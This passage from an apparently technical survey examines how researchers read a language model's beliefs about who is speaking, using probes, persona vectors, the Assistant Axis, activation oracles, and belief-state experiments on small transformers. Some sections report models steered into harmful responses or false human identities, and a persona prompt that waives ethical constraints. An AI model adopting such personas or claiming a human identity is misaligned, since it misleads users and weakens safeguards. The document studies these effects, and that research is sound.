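| Who really wrote it | The probability of each author given the activations, with the training set's prior |
| Which persona the prompt assigned | How likely it is that each prompt produced these activations |
| Who speaks in a sampled continuation | The model's implicit weights, apart from the judge's mistakes |
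| Who the model names when asked | The model's stated answer |

The third row is the one to use for a distribution over speakers. If the teenager speaks in one out of five continuations after a certain kind of text, the probe minimizes its log-loss by assigning the teenager a probability of 20%.

Joshi and colleagues came close to reading the distribution from activations in an experiment on Alpaca, an early instruction-trained model. They asked it questions that invite common misconceptions, labeled each answer as truthful or not, and trained a probe to predict the label from the activations at the end of the question. The probe's best accuracy was about 70%, compared with about 61% for always predicting "untruthful" on a test set of 164 of the questions. They recorded only Alpaca's most probable answer to each question, so the labels don't show how often it would answer truthfully if sampled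 repeatedly.

The fine-tuning results are better evidence that something general controls truthfulness. Training Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions raised its share of truthful answers to unrelated ones from 39% to 74%, and training on false answers lowered it to 10%. Training on ordinary quiz questions didn't raise the share. A shared "truthful persona" would explain these results, though the experiments don't show which features the model uses to group truthful sources.

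### The chatbot's picture of its user

Chen and colleagues carried out the best-known study of this kind on the chat version of Llama 2. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 write conversations with imaginary users of a given age, gender, education level or socioeconomic status, and trained probes to predict these attributes. The *reading probes* used activations from the end of an added sentence, such as "I think the gender of this user is". The *control probes* used activations from the end of the user's last message.

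The researchers tested whether the directions affected behavior by adding a probe's scaled weights to the residual stream while the model answered. For each attribute, they asked 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and generated two answers to each, pushed in opposite directions. GPT-4 then had to identify which answer had been pushed which way, where guessing would succeed half the time.

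| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always naming the largest group | 25% | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Accuracy of reading probes | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Accuracy of control probes | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Accuracy of Garg's text-only classifier | 98% | 92% | 97% | 96% |
| Steering success with reading probes | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Steering success with control probes | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

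The fourth row comes from Garg, who trained a classifier on the same conversations using only counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters. It needs no language model, and it matched the reading probes to within sampling error. Activations can't contain more information about the user than the conversation does, but deeper layers may put the same information into a form that a linear probe can use more easily. That could explain why accuracy rose in deeper layers, which Chen and colleagues had taken as evidence that their probes did more than pick up the raw text.

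Garg's result doesn't show that Llama 2 lacks a representation of its user, because the conversations were written to reveal the fictional users' attributes, which leaves a probe almost no room to outperform a word count. The steering results are much stronger evidence that the model has such a representation. When the researchers pushed the activations toward low socioeconomic status, the chatbot said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, though it had suggested some before. The control probes steered successfully on 117 of the 120 questions, compared with 105 for the reading probes, even though the reading probes were more accurate on every attribute. Evidently, the best direction for decoding an attribute isn't always the best one for changing how the model uses it.

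Chen and colleagues also showed 19 people the probes' output as they chatted. After six turns, the probes were right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. However, all the participants had college degrees, at least 17 were in the adult age group, and 11 were women. Classifying everyone as a college-educated adult woman would have given an average accuracy of at least 82%.

In one session the probe classified a man as a woman, and the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. The probe was wrong about his gender but right about how the model was treating him. The researchers saw this several times, which suggests the probes tracked something the model used, but they don't report how often the probes' classifications and the model's behavior disagreed.

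Later work has used conversations with real people. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) trained probes on Gemma and Llama activations from two such datasets. In some of the later layers, the probes did better than both random guessing and always choosing the largest group, except when predicting education from Gemma's activations in one dataset. But if people in different groups talk about different things, a probe may be detecting the topic rather than the group.

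### Readers that don't need a list of labels

A linear probe detects only the property it was trained to detect. *Sparse autoencoders* avoid this limit because they are trained without labels. They break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and researchers name each feature after looking at the texts that activate it. Marks and colleagues, in their post on *the persona selection model*, cite features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm that are active when people in the training text show those traits. Strengthening one of these features also brings out its trait in the Assistant. Features found in a base model usually work in its post-trained version too, so the two models seem to represent characters in similar ways.

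Other researchers train one language model to read another's activations. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains decoders to extract a model's beliefs about its user, for example that the user is paranoid. It reports that the decoders outperformed asking the model directly, worked in new contexts, and predicted how the model would behave after targeted changes to its activations. The last result matters most here because it concerns the model's behavior. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) adds an encoder that reduces the activations to a short list of concepts, and the decoder has to answer from that list. It also reports recovering hidden attributes of the user.

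The labels for such decoders can also come from the model itself. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) describes an earlier decoder trained on beliefs the model had revealed. That decoder belongs in the bottom half of the table of labels above.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) takes this approach furthest by using a model meant to answer any question about another model's activations, so an experimenter could ask it who is speaking. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes a version in which the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study and receives one list of activations for each token.

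Using an oracle brings back the problems of stated answers. An oracle may fail to report something that the activations contain. It may also reconstruct the text from the activations and infer the author from that text, so its answer would reflect its own inference rather than the original model's. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that the developers of one oracle warned that it often answers even when its confidence is low, and that another team found about half of the free-text answers on safety tasks too generic to check. One remedy is to sample several answers and keep only those that mostly agree, but the level of agreement may not match the original model's probabilities.

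*Circuit tracing* starts with an output and works back to the neurons that produced it. In a case study from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a user mentions lifting heavy weights and asks for the fact box of an imaginary Wikipedia article about themselves. The researchers write the start of the reply so that the model has to state the user's gender next. Any neurons the tracing finds must have contributed to that statement. The researchers call the dataset relatively contrived, and what a model writes in a fact box may differ from what it assumes about a user without being asked.

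### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* in 2025. The method, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language. The experimenter collects activations from responses that show the trait and responses that don't, and subtracts one average from the other:

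$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{trait}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{no trait})$$

Adding a multiple of *v* to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. An activation's *projection* is how far it lies along *v*. Measuring it shows whether the trait is increasing during a conversation or after training, but the formula doesn't convert this distance into a probability.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to whole characters in three post-trained models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from lawyer to ghost, with five prompts per role. A judge removed the responses that didn't express the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for each role.

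In all three models, these vectors varied most along a direction from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The default Assistant was close to the reviewer and consultant end. Lu and colleagues then defined the *Assistant Axis* as the Assistant's average activation minus the average of the role vectors.

Moving activations along the axis changes the model's behavior. When told to be an economist, Qwen normally still described itself as a language model, but after the researchers pushed its activations away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. In Qwen and Llama, preventing the projection from falling below a set level reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a malicious persona, without lowering performance on four benchmarks.

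Even so, a position on the axis measures how much the current response resembles the Assistant's, not how probable the Assistant is. Lu and colleagues often computed two vectors for the same role that differed in how fully the model adopted it, one from responses that fully adopted the role and one from responses where the model played along but still called itself an AI. Different characters can also share a position. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, though the demon leads to more harmful answers. And when the researchers kept pushing the model away from the Assistant, the character itself changed and often became mystical and theatrical, whereas a probability can't rise above 100%.

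The timing of the measurement also matters, because the role vectors are averages of activations over a response the model has already written. The response reveals the speaker, so any initial uncertainty about the speaker is mostly gone. Measuring the posterior after the original text requires the activations from the last token of that text.

A posterior should also accumulate evidence over a whole conversation. Lu and colleagues found that the content of the latest user message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next response's position on the axis. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker who deals in inside information. Its projection onto the axis fell when the user asked about the broker's background and rose when the user asked for explanations. The user was addressing the same character throughout, so the projection seems to depend partly on the kind of text the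 model is writing.

Some evidence suggests that the axis predates post-training. The main directions in Gemma's base model were nearly the same as those in the post-trained model. However, the researchers got the base model's directions by having it read the post-trained model's responses, so some of the similarity may come from the shared text.

### An even bet or a blended character

Suppose that the lawyer's texts have an average projection of +10 on a direction for formality and the teenager's have −10. After "I shall be late", the model's activation projects to +6. If a model's activation were the average of its personas' activations, weighted by the posterior, then a posterior of 80% lawyer and 20% teenager would give exactly +6. A single, moderately formal writer would also give +6, so the projection alone can't distinguish uncertainty between the two characters from a blend of them.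 A projection of 0 could also mean that the text contains no information about formality.

Personality traits are easy to blend. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes work that combines persona vectors for several traits to control them together. This produces one character with all of them rather than a choice between characters.

The model's continuations can distinguish a bet from a blend. Under a bet, each new word is evidence about who is speaking, so the projections should move apart as the model writes. If the next word is "cuz", the lawyer's probability falls to 9% and the projection should fall to about −8. After any other word, the projection should rise to about +7. Over a longer continuation, most runs should end up near one of the two extremes. Under a blend, the projections should stay near +6, apart from brief reactions to individual words. An experimenter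 would need to sample many continuations, record the projection at every token, and compare how spread out the projections are early and late in the continuations.

Behavior alone can sometimes rule out a simple split of probability between two characters. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how far a model adopts a persona's identity and how far its behavior changes. One fine-tuned model had picked up a persona named Thor, a self-described AI that "exposes threats to the AI community". With a prompt that waived ethical constraints, the model called itself Thor in all 8 runs but refused all 40 harmful requests. If it divided its probability between the ordinary Assistant and a Thor who complies with such requests, Thor's share would have to be at least 69% to fit the naming result and at most 7% to fit the refusals, at 95% confidence. Unless a harmful request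 itself shifts the probabilities that much, a blend with Thor's name and the Assistant's values fits better.

Projecting an activation onto one direction also discards nearly everything else in it. A model's activations may have the same projection on formality when it is unsure whether the writer is formal or informal as when it represents the writer as moderately formal, but differ along some other direction. An experimenter could look for such a direction by training a probe to distinguish activations on texts whose authorship is uncertain from activations on texts by writers known to be moderately formal.

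### Testing a probe for speakers

A probe's score is worth reporting only if it at least matches that of a text-only classifier like Garg's. A *control task* measures how much the probe can learn by itself. For example, an experimenter can label ten of 20 writers "formal" at random and train a probe on some of the 20 writers' texts. If this probe does as well on their other texts as a probe trained on the real labels, the real-label probe may also only be recognizing individual writers. Testing on writers who weren't in the training set rules this out.

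Ambiguity in the text also limits how high scores can go. If every text were as ambiguous as "I shall be late", even a perfect reader would be right only 80% of the time. Garg shows this limit with transformers that had to infer a hidden quantity from noisy data. When the data became less informative, the highest *R*² (the share of the variation explained) that anyone could have achieved fell from 0.76 to 0.40. The probe's *R*² fell from 0.64 to 0.34, but that was still about 85% of the maximum, so the drop doesn't indicate a failure of the model.

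A probe's probabilities matter when a text is ambiguous, but probes are usually trained on clear texts. Chen and colleagues trained each probe's 5,120 weights on at most 3,600 conversations. A linear probe with more weights than examples can almost always separate its training data perfectly, and then the log-loss keeps falling as the weights grow and the outputs approach 0% and 100%. Only a penalty on large weights stops this, so the experimenter's choice of penalty largely determines whether a clear case gets 95% or 99.9%. To calibrate a probe of the probabilities the model gives to personas, the experimenter has to find texts that the probe rates at, say, 70% and check that the persona speaks in about 70% of the model's continuations.

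A probe that works on one set of personas may have learned something specific to them. Garg compares earlier results from probes that classify statements as true or false. Probes trained on sentences saying one number is larger than another were 7% accurate on "smaller than" sentences with one Llama model, and 55% accurate with a bigger one. Probes trained on both kinds of sentence judged Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy, while a classifier that saw only the wording performed at chance. A similar test for speakers would train a formality probe on lawyers and teenagers, then try it on judges, rappers and Victorian children.

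Of these tests, only interventions show whether the model uses the direction, and most interventions test a weak prediction. Steering shows that the model would respond to the information if it were there. To find out whether the model was already relying on the information, the experimenter has to remove it and see whether the continuations still suit their speakers. One way to remove it is to give every text the same probe score. The model may also store the information in several places. Lu and colleagues had to limit the projection at several layers at once to get a useful effect, so finding no effect from a change at one layer is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information.

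If the probe measures the model's weights on the two speakers, it should also predict the size of the change. Lowering the probe's total by 1.39 after "I shall be late" should reduce the lawyer's share of continuations from 80% to 50%, without changing traits unrelated to the two speakers. Lu and colleagues ran part of this test on two base models. They gave the models openings such as "My job is to", pushed the activations toward the Assistant, and classified 400 completions at each strength. As the strength increased, more completions described supportive and professional work, such as a therapist's or a consultant's, and fewer mentioned religious purposes. The shares of different speakers moved in the expected direction, but the researchers had no probe to predict the size of the shift.

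## How well do these methods work when the right answer is known?

Nobody can calculate the correct posterior for human-written text, so experiments on real language models can't show whether a readout gives the right percentages. To check that, researchers train small transformers on artificial sequences. The processes that generate these sequences stand in for personas. Researchers choose the processes and how often each one occurs, so they can calculate the exact posterior at every token.

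### A mixture of two coins

Suppose every training sequence consists of flips of a single coin. Half the sequences come from coin A, which lands heads 80% of the time, and half from coin B, which lands heads 30% of the time. The training data contain only the flips. After heads, heads, tails, the prior times the likelihood is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.0640 for A and 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.0315 for B. A's posterior probability is therefore 0.0640 / 0.0955, or 67%.

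| Flips so far | Posterior for A | Posterior for B | Forecast for heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| H | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| HH | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| HHT | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.64 |

An experimenter who knows both coins can calculate the weight the transformer implicitly puts on each one from its forecast. If it gives heads a probability of 60% after HHT, its weight on A must be (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30), or 60%, while the correct weight is 67%. With a third coin, the same forecast could fit many different sets of weights.

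Continuation sampling is easy to check in this setting. About 67% of long continuations of HHT should settle near 80% heads and the rest near 30%, so no judge has to guess who is speaking. The experimenter can train a linear probe on the exact posterior instead of on labels that name the coin. Likelihood scoring takes more preparation, because the experimenter has to indicate the coin to a transformer whose vocabulary has only two words. The experimenter can begin some of the training sequences with a marker for the coin. Another option is to put a long run of the coin's earlier flips before the ones to be scored, much as Hu and colleagues did with film reviews.

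An experimenter can't ask the transformer which coin it is seeing, because it has no language. Adding a token that means "which coin?" and training the transformer on the correct answers would only test how well a network learns from labeled examples, and nobody trains chat models on exact posteriors over authors. The experiments below therefore don't test stated answers.

### Belief states

Unlike a coin with a fixed heads-rate, a speaker may change partway through a sequence, for example by switching subject or losing patience. A *hidden Markov model* allows for such changes. It has several hidden states, and at each step it produces a token and then stays in the same state or moves to another, with fixed probabilities. An observer who sees only the tokens can at best assign a probability to each state, and these probabilities together are the *belief state*.

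Write the belief state as a row of probabilities η, and let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that a source in state *i* produces the token *x* and moves to state *j*. After the observer sees *x*, the new belief state is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where **1** is a column of ones. The top multiplies each state's probability by the probability of the token and carries the result over to the next state. The bottom rescales the results so that they add up to one. This is Bayes' rule with an extra step for the source's own movement.

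*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a source that produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats this cycle. Someone who knows the rule but starts reading at a random point still has to work out where in the cycle the source is.

| Digits seen | Probability that the next digit is the fixed 0 / the fixed 1 / the random one | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the digit after it is 0 |
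|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 50% | 25% |

Every row has a different belief state but the same 50% forecast for the next digit. A transformer that kept only this forecast would predict badly one step later. Training therefore favors preserving the belief state, even though the log-loss at each position depends only on the next token.

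For their first experiment, Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a process with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty, and the exact beliefs for all possible sequences form an intricate fractal inside it. The researchers recorded the 64 numbers in the last layer's residual stream at every token and used linear regression to find the *W* and *c* that best satisfied

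$$b \approx W a + c$$

where *a* is the list of activations and *b* is the exact belief state. This is a linear probe whose targets are probabilities.

The probe's outputs reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a typical error of about two percentage points. A regression on 64 numbers can fit many patterns by chance, so the researchers ran several controls. When they fitted the probe on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%, the error was similar. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the probe put every input near the center of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so the probe wasn't just recovering the input text from activations that happened to preserve it.

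However, the next-token forecast largely determines the belief state in this process, so a transformer that represented only its forecast could have passed. The second experiment avoided this problem by using a process that repeatedly generates two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. This process has 36 possible belief states, many of which share a next-token forecast. Distances between the transformer's representations followed the distances between the exact belief states (*R*² = 0.95) much more closely than the distances between the forecasts (*R*² = 0.31). This is strong evidence that the transformer kept information about the source that it didn't need to predict the next token.

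Shai and colleagues had to combine activations from all the layers to find a good linear representation of the belief states, because no single layer contained one. The last layer could discard distinctions that no longer affected the next token. A probe for speakers trained on one layer could miss a posterior for the same reason. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves this task perfectly without any linear representation of the belief states. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a model has no posterior.

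The experiments didn't include changing the activations to see whether the forecasts changed as Bayes' rule requires, so they show that the belief states are present but not how the transformer uses them.

### Several attributes at once

A speaker has a profession, an age, a mood and other attributes. With five attributes that each have three possible values, there are 3⁵ = 243 kinds of speaker, and a full posterior over them takes 242 numbers, since the probabilities sum to 1. A separate distribution for each attribute takes two numbers, or ten for all five.

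In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues tested which of these a transformer learns. They ran five small processes side by side, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, and combined their outputs into a single token. The vocabulary had 432 of these tokens and a start marker, and nothing in the data indicated that a token had parts.

The number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variance in the transformer's activations fell from about 100 at the start of training to 11 by the end. The theory predicted 10 for separate distributions and 135 for a full posterior. The main transformer's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for a full posterior, but versions with up to 480 dimensions gave similar results. The five distributions also lay in nearly perpendicular directions, which should make it possible to read one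 without interference from the others.

Recording a separate distribution for each attribute loses nothing if the attributes are independent given the text, but the attributes of real speakers often aren't. Suppose the correct posterior is 80% for a middle-aged lawyer and 20% for a teenage student. The separate distributions are then 80% middle-aged and 20% teenage, and 80% lawyer and 20% student. Multiplying them gives 64% for the middle-aged lawyer, 4% for the teenage student, and 16% each for a teenage lawyer and a middle-aged student. Probes for age and profession would both be correct, but the combined distribution would put 32% of its weight on people to whom the correct posterior gives no probability.

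To test whether transformers make this kind of mistake, the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones. A random token carries no information about any of the five processes, and an observer can't be sure which tokens are random, so the correct beliefs about the five become correlated. With 20% of tokens replaced, the activations still ended close to the ten-dimensional arrangement. With more noise, the activations reached it within a few hundred training steps and only later spread into more dimensions, which recovered some of the lost accuracy.

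Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues conclude that transformers are biased toward treating the world as made of separate parts, even when this makes them somewhat less accurate. The evidence for an early bias is good. But the dimension count ignores 5% of the variance, and a small amount of variance can matter a great deal to a forecast, so the transformer may have kept more of the correlations between parts than the count suggests. It would be sensible to train speaker probes on combinations such as "teenage lawyer" as well as on single attributes.

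### Predictive Monte Carlo

These probes all learned from an exact posterior, so nobody can train them in the same way on human text. *Predictive Monte Carlo* recovers a distribution from generated sequences alone. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, apply it to *Bayes-filtered transformers*, which are transformers trained on sequences made in two steps, by drawing a process from a prior and then drawing the sequence from that process. The two coins would produce one. Because training is never perfect, such a transformer may have picked up a different prior from the one in its data. The method works like this:

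1. Start with an empty prompt to measure the prior, or with a given sequence to measure the posterior.
2. Generate a long continuation, drawing each token from the transformer's forecast.
3. From the whole sequence, calculate the quantity that defines the process, such as the share of heads.
4. Repeat this many times. The spread of the results estimates the implicit prior or posterior.

This method is closely related to the martingale posterior, but here the experimenter can compare the result with an exact answer. For the two coins, half of the runs from an empty prompt should end near 80% heads and half near 30%. If the prompt is HHT, 67% of the runs should end near 80% heads and 33% near 30%. With 2,000 flips, the standard error of a run's heads-rate is about one percentage point, so the two groups can't be confused.

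The method needs no list of candidates. If the transformer had learned a third coin, it would show up as a third group. But the experimenter must know which quantity distinguishes the processes. For example, a source that alternates regularly and a random source with the same share of heads would fall into the same group.

Baker and colleagues checked the method's estimate of the prior on two kinds of binary sequence. In the first kind, each sequence has its own rate of ones, drawn from a prior that favors rates near 0% and 100%. In the second, the chance of each digit depends on the digit before it. They generated 5,000 sequences of 2,000 tokens from each trained transformer (10 million token predictions) and plotted the results against the exact prior. They also ran the same procedure on exact Bayesian forecasts to separate error due to finite sampling from error due to the transformer.

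In most of the tests, prompts chosen using the samples produced the intended outputs about as well as prompts chosen using the exact prior. The recovered prior was therefore at least accurate enough for choosing prompts.

Aswadi and colleagues also tested posteriors. They trained a transformer on binary sequences in which every rate of ones was equally likely, then gave it a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros. By Bayes' rule, the posterior for the rate has a mean of 17.6% and a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. The sampled posterior closely matched the exact one.

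Another of their experiments is more like identifying a speaker. Each training sequence was a series of balls from one of eight imaginary urns, which held 12 kinds of balls in different proportions. The balls are like words, and an urn is like a speaker with favorite words. From an empty prompt, the method recovered a prior concentrated on those eight urns. After 16 balls from one urn, the sampled posterior matched the exact one. The method also worked for eight linear regression problems and for four processes in which each token depends on the one before, though the match was less clear for those processes.

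For a regression problem that wasn't among the eight, the sampled posterior matched neither the exact posterior over the eight problems nor the posterior over all possible problems. Aswadi and colleagues suggest that either the transformer really departed from both or its forecasts violated the conditions that make the samples meaningful, but they can't tell which. They didn't check those conditions because no practical test exists. When the samples match an exact answer, the match is enough evidence without such a test. Human text has no exact answer to compare against, so an experimenter would face the same uncertainty with every result.

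### What happens when there are many sources

The number of processes in the training data affects the prior that a transformer learns. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on sequences of up to 16 examples. Each example had an input of eight numbers and an output that was a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. Each sequence used one set of weights, which the transformer had to infer from the examples. The researchers varied how many sets of weights the training data contained.

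Two Bayesian predictors served as baselines for the transformers. The *memorizing predictor*, as later papers call it, has a prior over exactly the sets of weights in the training data. No predictor can do better on that data. The *generalizing predictor* has a prior over all possible weights, including those not seen in training.

Transformers trained on up to about 64 sets of weights behaved like the memorizing predictor, doing very well on those sets and badly on new ones. With more sets, they moved toward the generalizing predictor and away from the Bayesian answer for their own training data. They did much better on new sets than the memorizing predictor, but worse on the training data than they could have. Above a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 sets, further training brought them even closer to the generalizing predictor.

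A language model that behaved like the memorizing predictor would attribute every new text to one of the authors in its training data and divide its probability among them. One that behaved like the generalizing predictor would attribute the text to someone with some combination of traits, drawn from a broad population rather than a fixed list. For this second model, a posterior over named authors would be accurate only as a description of whom the writer resembles.

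Comparing next-token forecasts alone can miss the difference between memorizing and generalizing. In the urn experiment, Aswadi and colleagues found that the sampled posterior moved from the memorizing answer toward the generalizing one as the number of urns grew, but the next-token forecasts at the same prompt length didn't show the change. Predictive Monte Carlo uses the same forecasts but follows them over a long sequence, where differences that hardly affect the next token can appear.

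Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the change as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. They model a transformer's forecast as a weighted average of the memorizing forecast *M* and the generalizing forecast *G*:

$$h = w\,M + (1-w)\,G, \qquad \log\frac{w}{1-w} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K^{\beta}$$

*N* is the amount of training, and Δ*L* is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training data. The last term penalizes that predictor for being more complex. The researchers estimate complexity by compressing the code and data each predictor needs, and they fit the constants α, β and γ to the transformer's forecasts. A list of thousands of urns takes up much more space than a rule for urns in general, so the penalty grows with the number of sources. Early in training, the penalty is larger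 than the Δ*L* term and the transformer generalizes. If training continues for long enough, the Δ*L* term becomes larger and the transformer starts to memorize.

Across 72 sets of experiments, the model explained on average 97% of the variation in the transformers' forecasts on regression, and its rank correlation with their forecasts on urns was 0.97. It also correctly predicted that the time before memorization takes over grows faster than the number of sources. Unlike Raventós and colleagues, Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift toward memorizing even with the largest number of sources they examined. Two checkpoints of the same model could therefore have different priors even though their data came from the same mixture.

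Raventós and colleagues describe the generalizing behavior as non-Bayesian. Wurgaft and colleagues answer that a learner can be Bayesian and still generalize if it also prefers simple solutions. That is a fair point about training, but it doesn't make the average of *M* and *G* a Bayesian response to a text. The weight *w* in their formula is fixed by the end of training, whereas a Bayesian who was unsure whether a text came from a familiar source would change it while reading. If *M* and *G* started with equal weight and the text was 20 times as probable under *G* as under *M*, the weight on *G* should rise from 50% to about 95%, but the formula would keep it at 50%. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their model only to sequences from the training sources, so the good fit doesn't show what happens with unfamiliar ones.

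The length of the text matters too. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares the losses of four idealized Bayesian predictors. Identifying the source works better with few sources and short sequences, but estimating the sequence's statistics directly works better with many sources and long sequences. A language model could likewise predict a long text by an unfamiliar writer well by tracking the writer's habits, without identifying whom the writer resembles.

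### Approximate updating

Exact Bayesian updating isn't always practical, even for a mixture that is simple to describe. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) studies sequences in which each token depends on one of the last few tokens, chosen at random. The probability of choosing each position varies between sequences, so the previous token usually matters most in some and an earlier token in others. The transformer isn't given these probabilities and has to infer them. The mixture is over positions in the text instead of speakers, but the calculation is of the same type, and the exact answer involves an integral with no simple formula.

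They show how a three-layer transformer could approximate it with one step of *mirror descent*, an optimization method suited to weights that must add up to one. The transformer starts from equal weights. For every token so far, it divides the credit for that token among the positions according to how well the word in each position predicts it. It then averages each position's credit over the tokens, multiplies the averages by a strength β, exponentiates them and rescales the results to add up to one.

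Suppose there are two positions, and that the first deserves 80%, 60% and 70% of the credit for three tokens. Its average credit is 70%, against 30% for the second. With β = 2, which gives the right answer when the evidence is weak, its estimated weight is

$$\frac{e^{2 \times 0.7}}{e^{2 \times 0.7} + e^{2 \times 0.3}} \approx 0.69$$

If all weights are equally likely beforehand, the exact posterior average is 0.68, so one step, which gives 0.69, is a very good approximation. But with 30 tokens in the same proportions, the exact answer rises to 0.94, while the formula still gives 0.69 because the average credit hasn't changed. Length normalization in likelihood scoring has the same problem. A larger β would suit the longer sequence but would be too large for the short one.

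D'Angelo and Flammarion report that transformers trained from scratch closely matched this construction in both their forecasts and their attention patterns. Deeper transformers performed about as well as several steps of mirror descent. The trained networks therefore seem to approximate the Bayesian answer with a different algorithm, which produces one best estimate of the weights without recording its uncertainty. That estimate is enough for the forecast, which depends only on the average weights. A probe for a full posterior could therefore fail on such a network even though its forecasts are nearly Bayesian.

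### From coins to human text

Baker and colleagues say that real-world transformers satisfy the mixture formula "at best loosely". One reason is that human text doesn't come with a list of its sources. In the artificial data, each sequence has one source, and the experimenter knows how many sources there are. A news article may quote three people and include an editor's changes, and the journalist who wrote it may write differently in private messages. To train a probe on an exact posterior, researchers would have to decide which of these count as separate sources, and they still wouldn't know the sources' true likelihoods.

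In principle, the theory of belief states can handle many speakers. Shai and colleagues suggest treating each user as a separate part of one very large hidden Markov model. A sequence that starts in one part stays there, so a language model would have to infer both who the user is and what state that user is in. They didn't test such a mixture, and the processes in their experiments had at most five hidden states. For natural language, they expect more hidden states than the residual stream has dimensions, so a language model would have to compress its beliefs. Nobody knows what information it would discard, but it might keep a precise distribution over common types of speaker and only a rough one over individuals.

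Predictive Monte Carlo is hard to apply here because it relies on very long continuations that settle to a stable quantity, such as the share of heads in a series of coin flips. After 2,000 tokens, a language model may have finished the letter it was writing and begun a different document, and no single number defines a speaker. Falck and colleagues also found that language models' forecasts drift when they continue even simple sequences. Aswadi and colleagues say it is unknown whether the method transfers to language models. Even for TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from small tables of data, attempts to verify the necessary conditions have been inconclusive because they require so much sampling.

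The failures in these experiments probably carry over to large language models better than the successes do. If a single layer can lack the posterior when there are only five hidden states, there is little reason to expect any one layer of a large language model to contain it. But an accurate probe in a network with a three-token vocabulary is weak evidence that a similar probe would work with a vocabulary of 100,000.

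Given the findings on memorizing and generalizing, a reasonable guess is that language models do both. They have seen millions of authors, most of them only briefly, and storing a profile of each would take a lot of capacity. A few authors wrote enough, or were quoted enough, for a profile to be worth storing. Desai and colleagues' finding that Claude Opus 5.5 could identify many writers it said it knew well, and none it said it didn't know, is consistent with this. The wider transformers that Wurgaft and colleagues trained also memorized more readily than narrower ones, so larger language models may memorize more individual authors. If these guesses are right, a sensible candidate set would combine some named people with broad types of writer, and the right combination would differ from model to model.

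An experiment between coins and web text seems feasible. A language model could write texts under five persona prompts, in chosen proportions and at temperature 1, and a second model could be trained on the texts without the prompts. The first model's log-probabilities would give the exact likelihood of each text under each persona, and Bayes' rule would combine these with the chosen proportions to give the correct posterior. Because the second model would learn ordinary language, the experimenter could also ask it who was writing, which is impossible with coins. The second model would have to be trained on these texts alone, since a model already trained on web text would already have a prior of its own.

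Aswadi and colleagues propose a smaller experiment with a similar aim. They would train a Bayes-filtered transformer on a mixture of behavioral personas, then use predictive Monte Carlo to track its posterior over those personas before, during and after exposure to examples of bad behavior. This could test whether the posterior moves toward malicious personas, as the persona selection model predicts.

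## How far do the methods agree on the same model?

We have no correct posterior to check against for human-written text, so the best available test is to apply several readouts to the same model and see whether they agree. Readouts that agree could still share a mistake. But if they disagree widely, either they measure different things or at least one is wrong.

### Four measurements of one model

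*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* makes the most detailed comparison of this kind for personas, using only Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles in each of 22 roles, including librarian, teenager, pirate, dragon and Shakespeare. It then judged the summaries in each of those roles and as the ordinary Assistant.

The *authorship claim rate* is the label probability of "Me" when the model is asked whether it wrote a summary. Ev(*g*; *e*) is the average of this rate over texts by writer *g* when the model judges them in role *e*.

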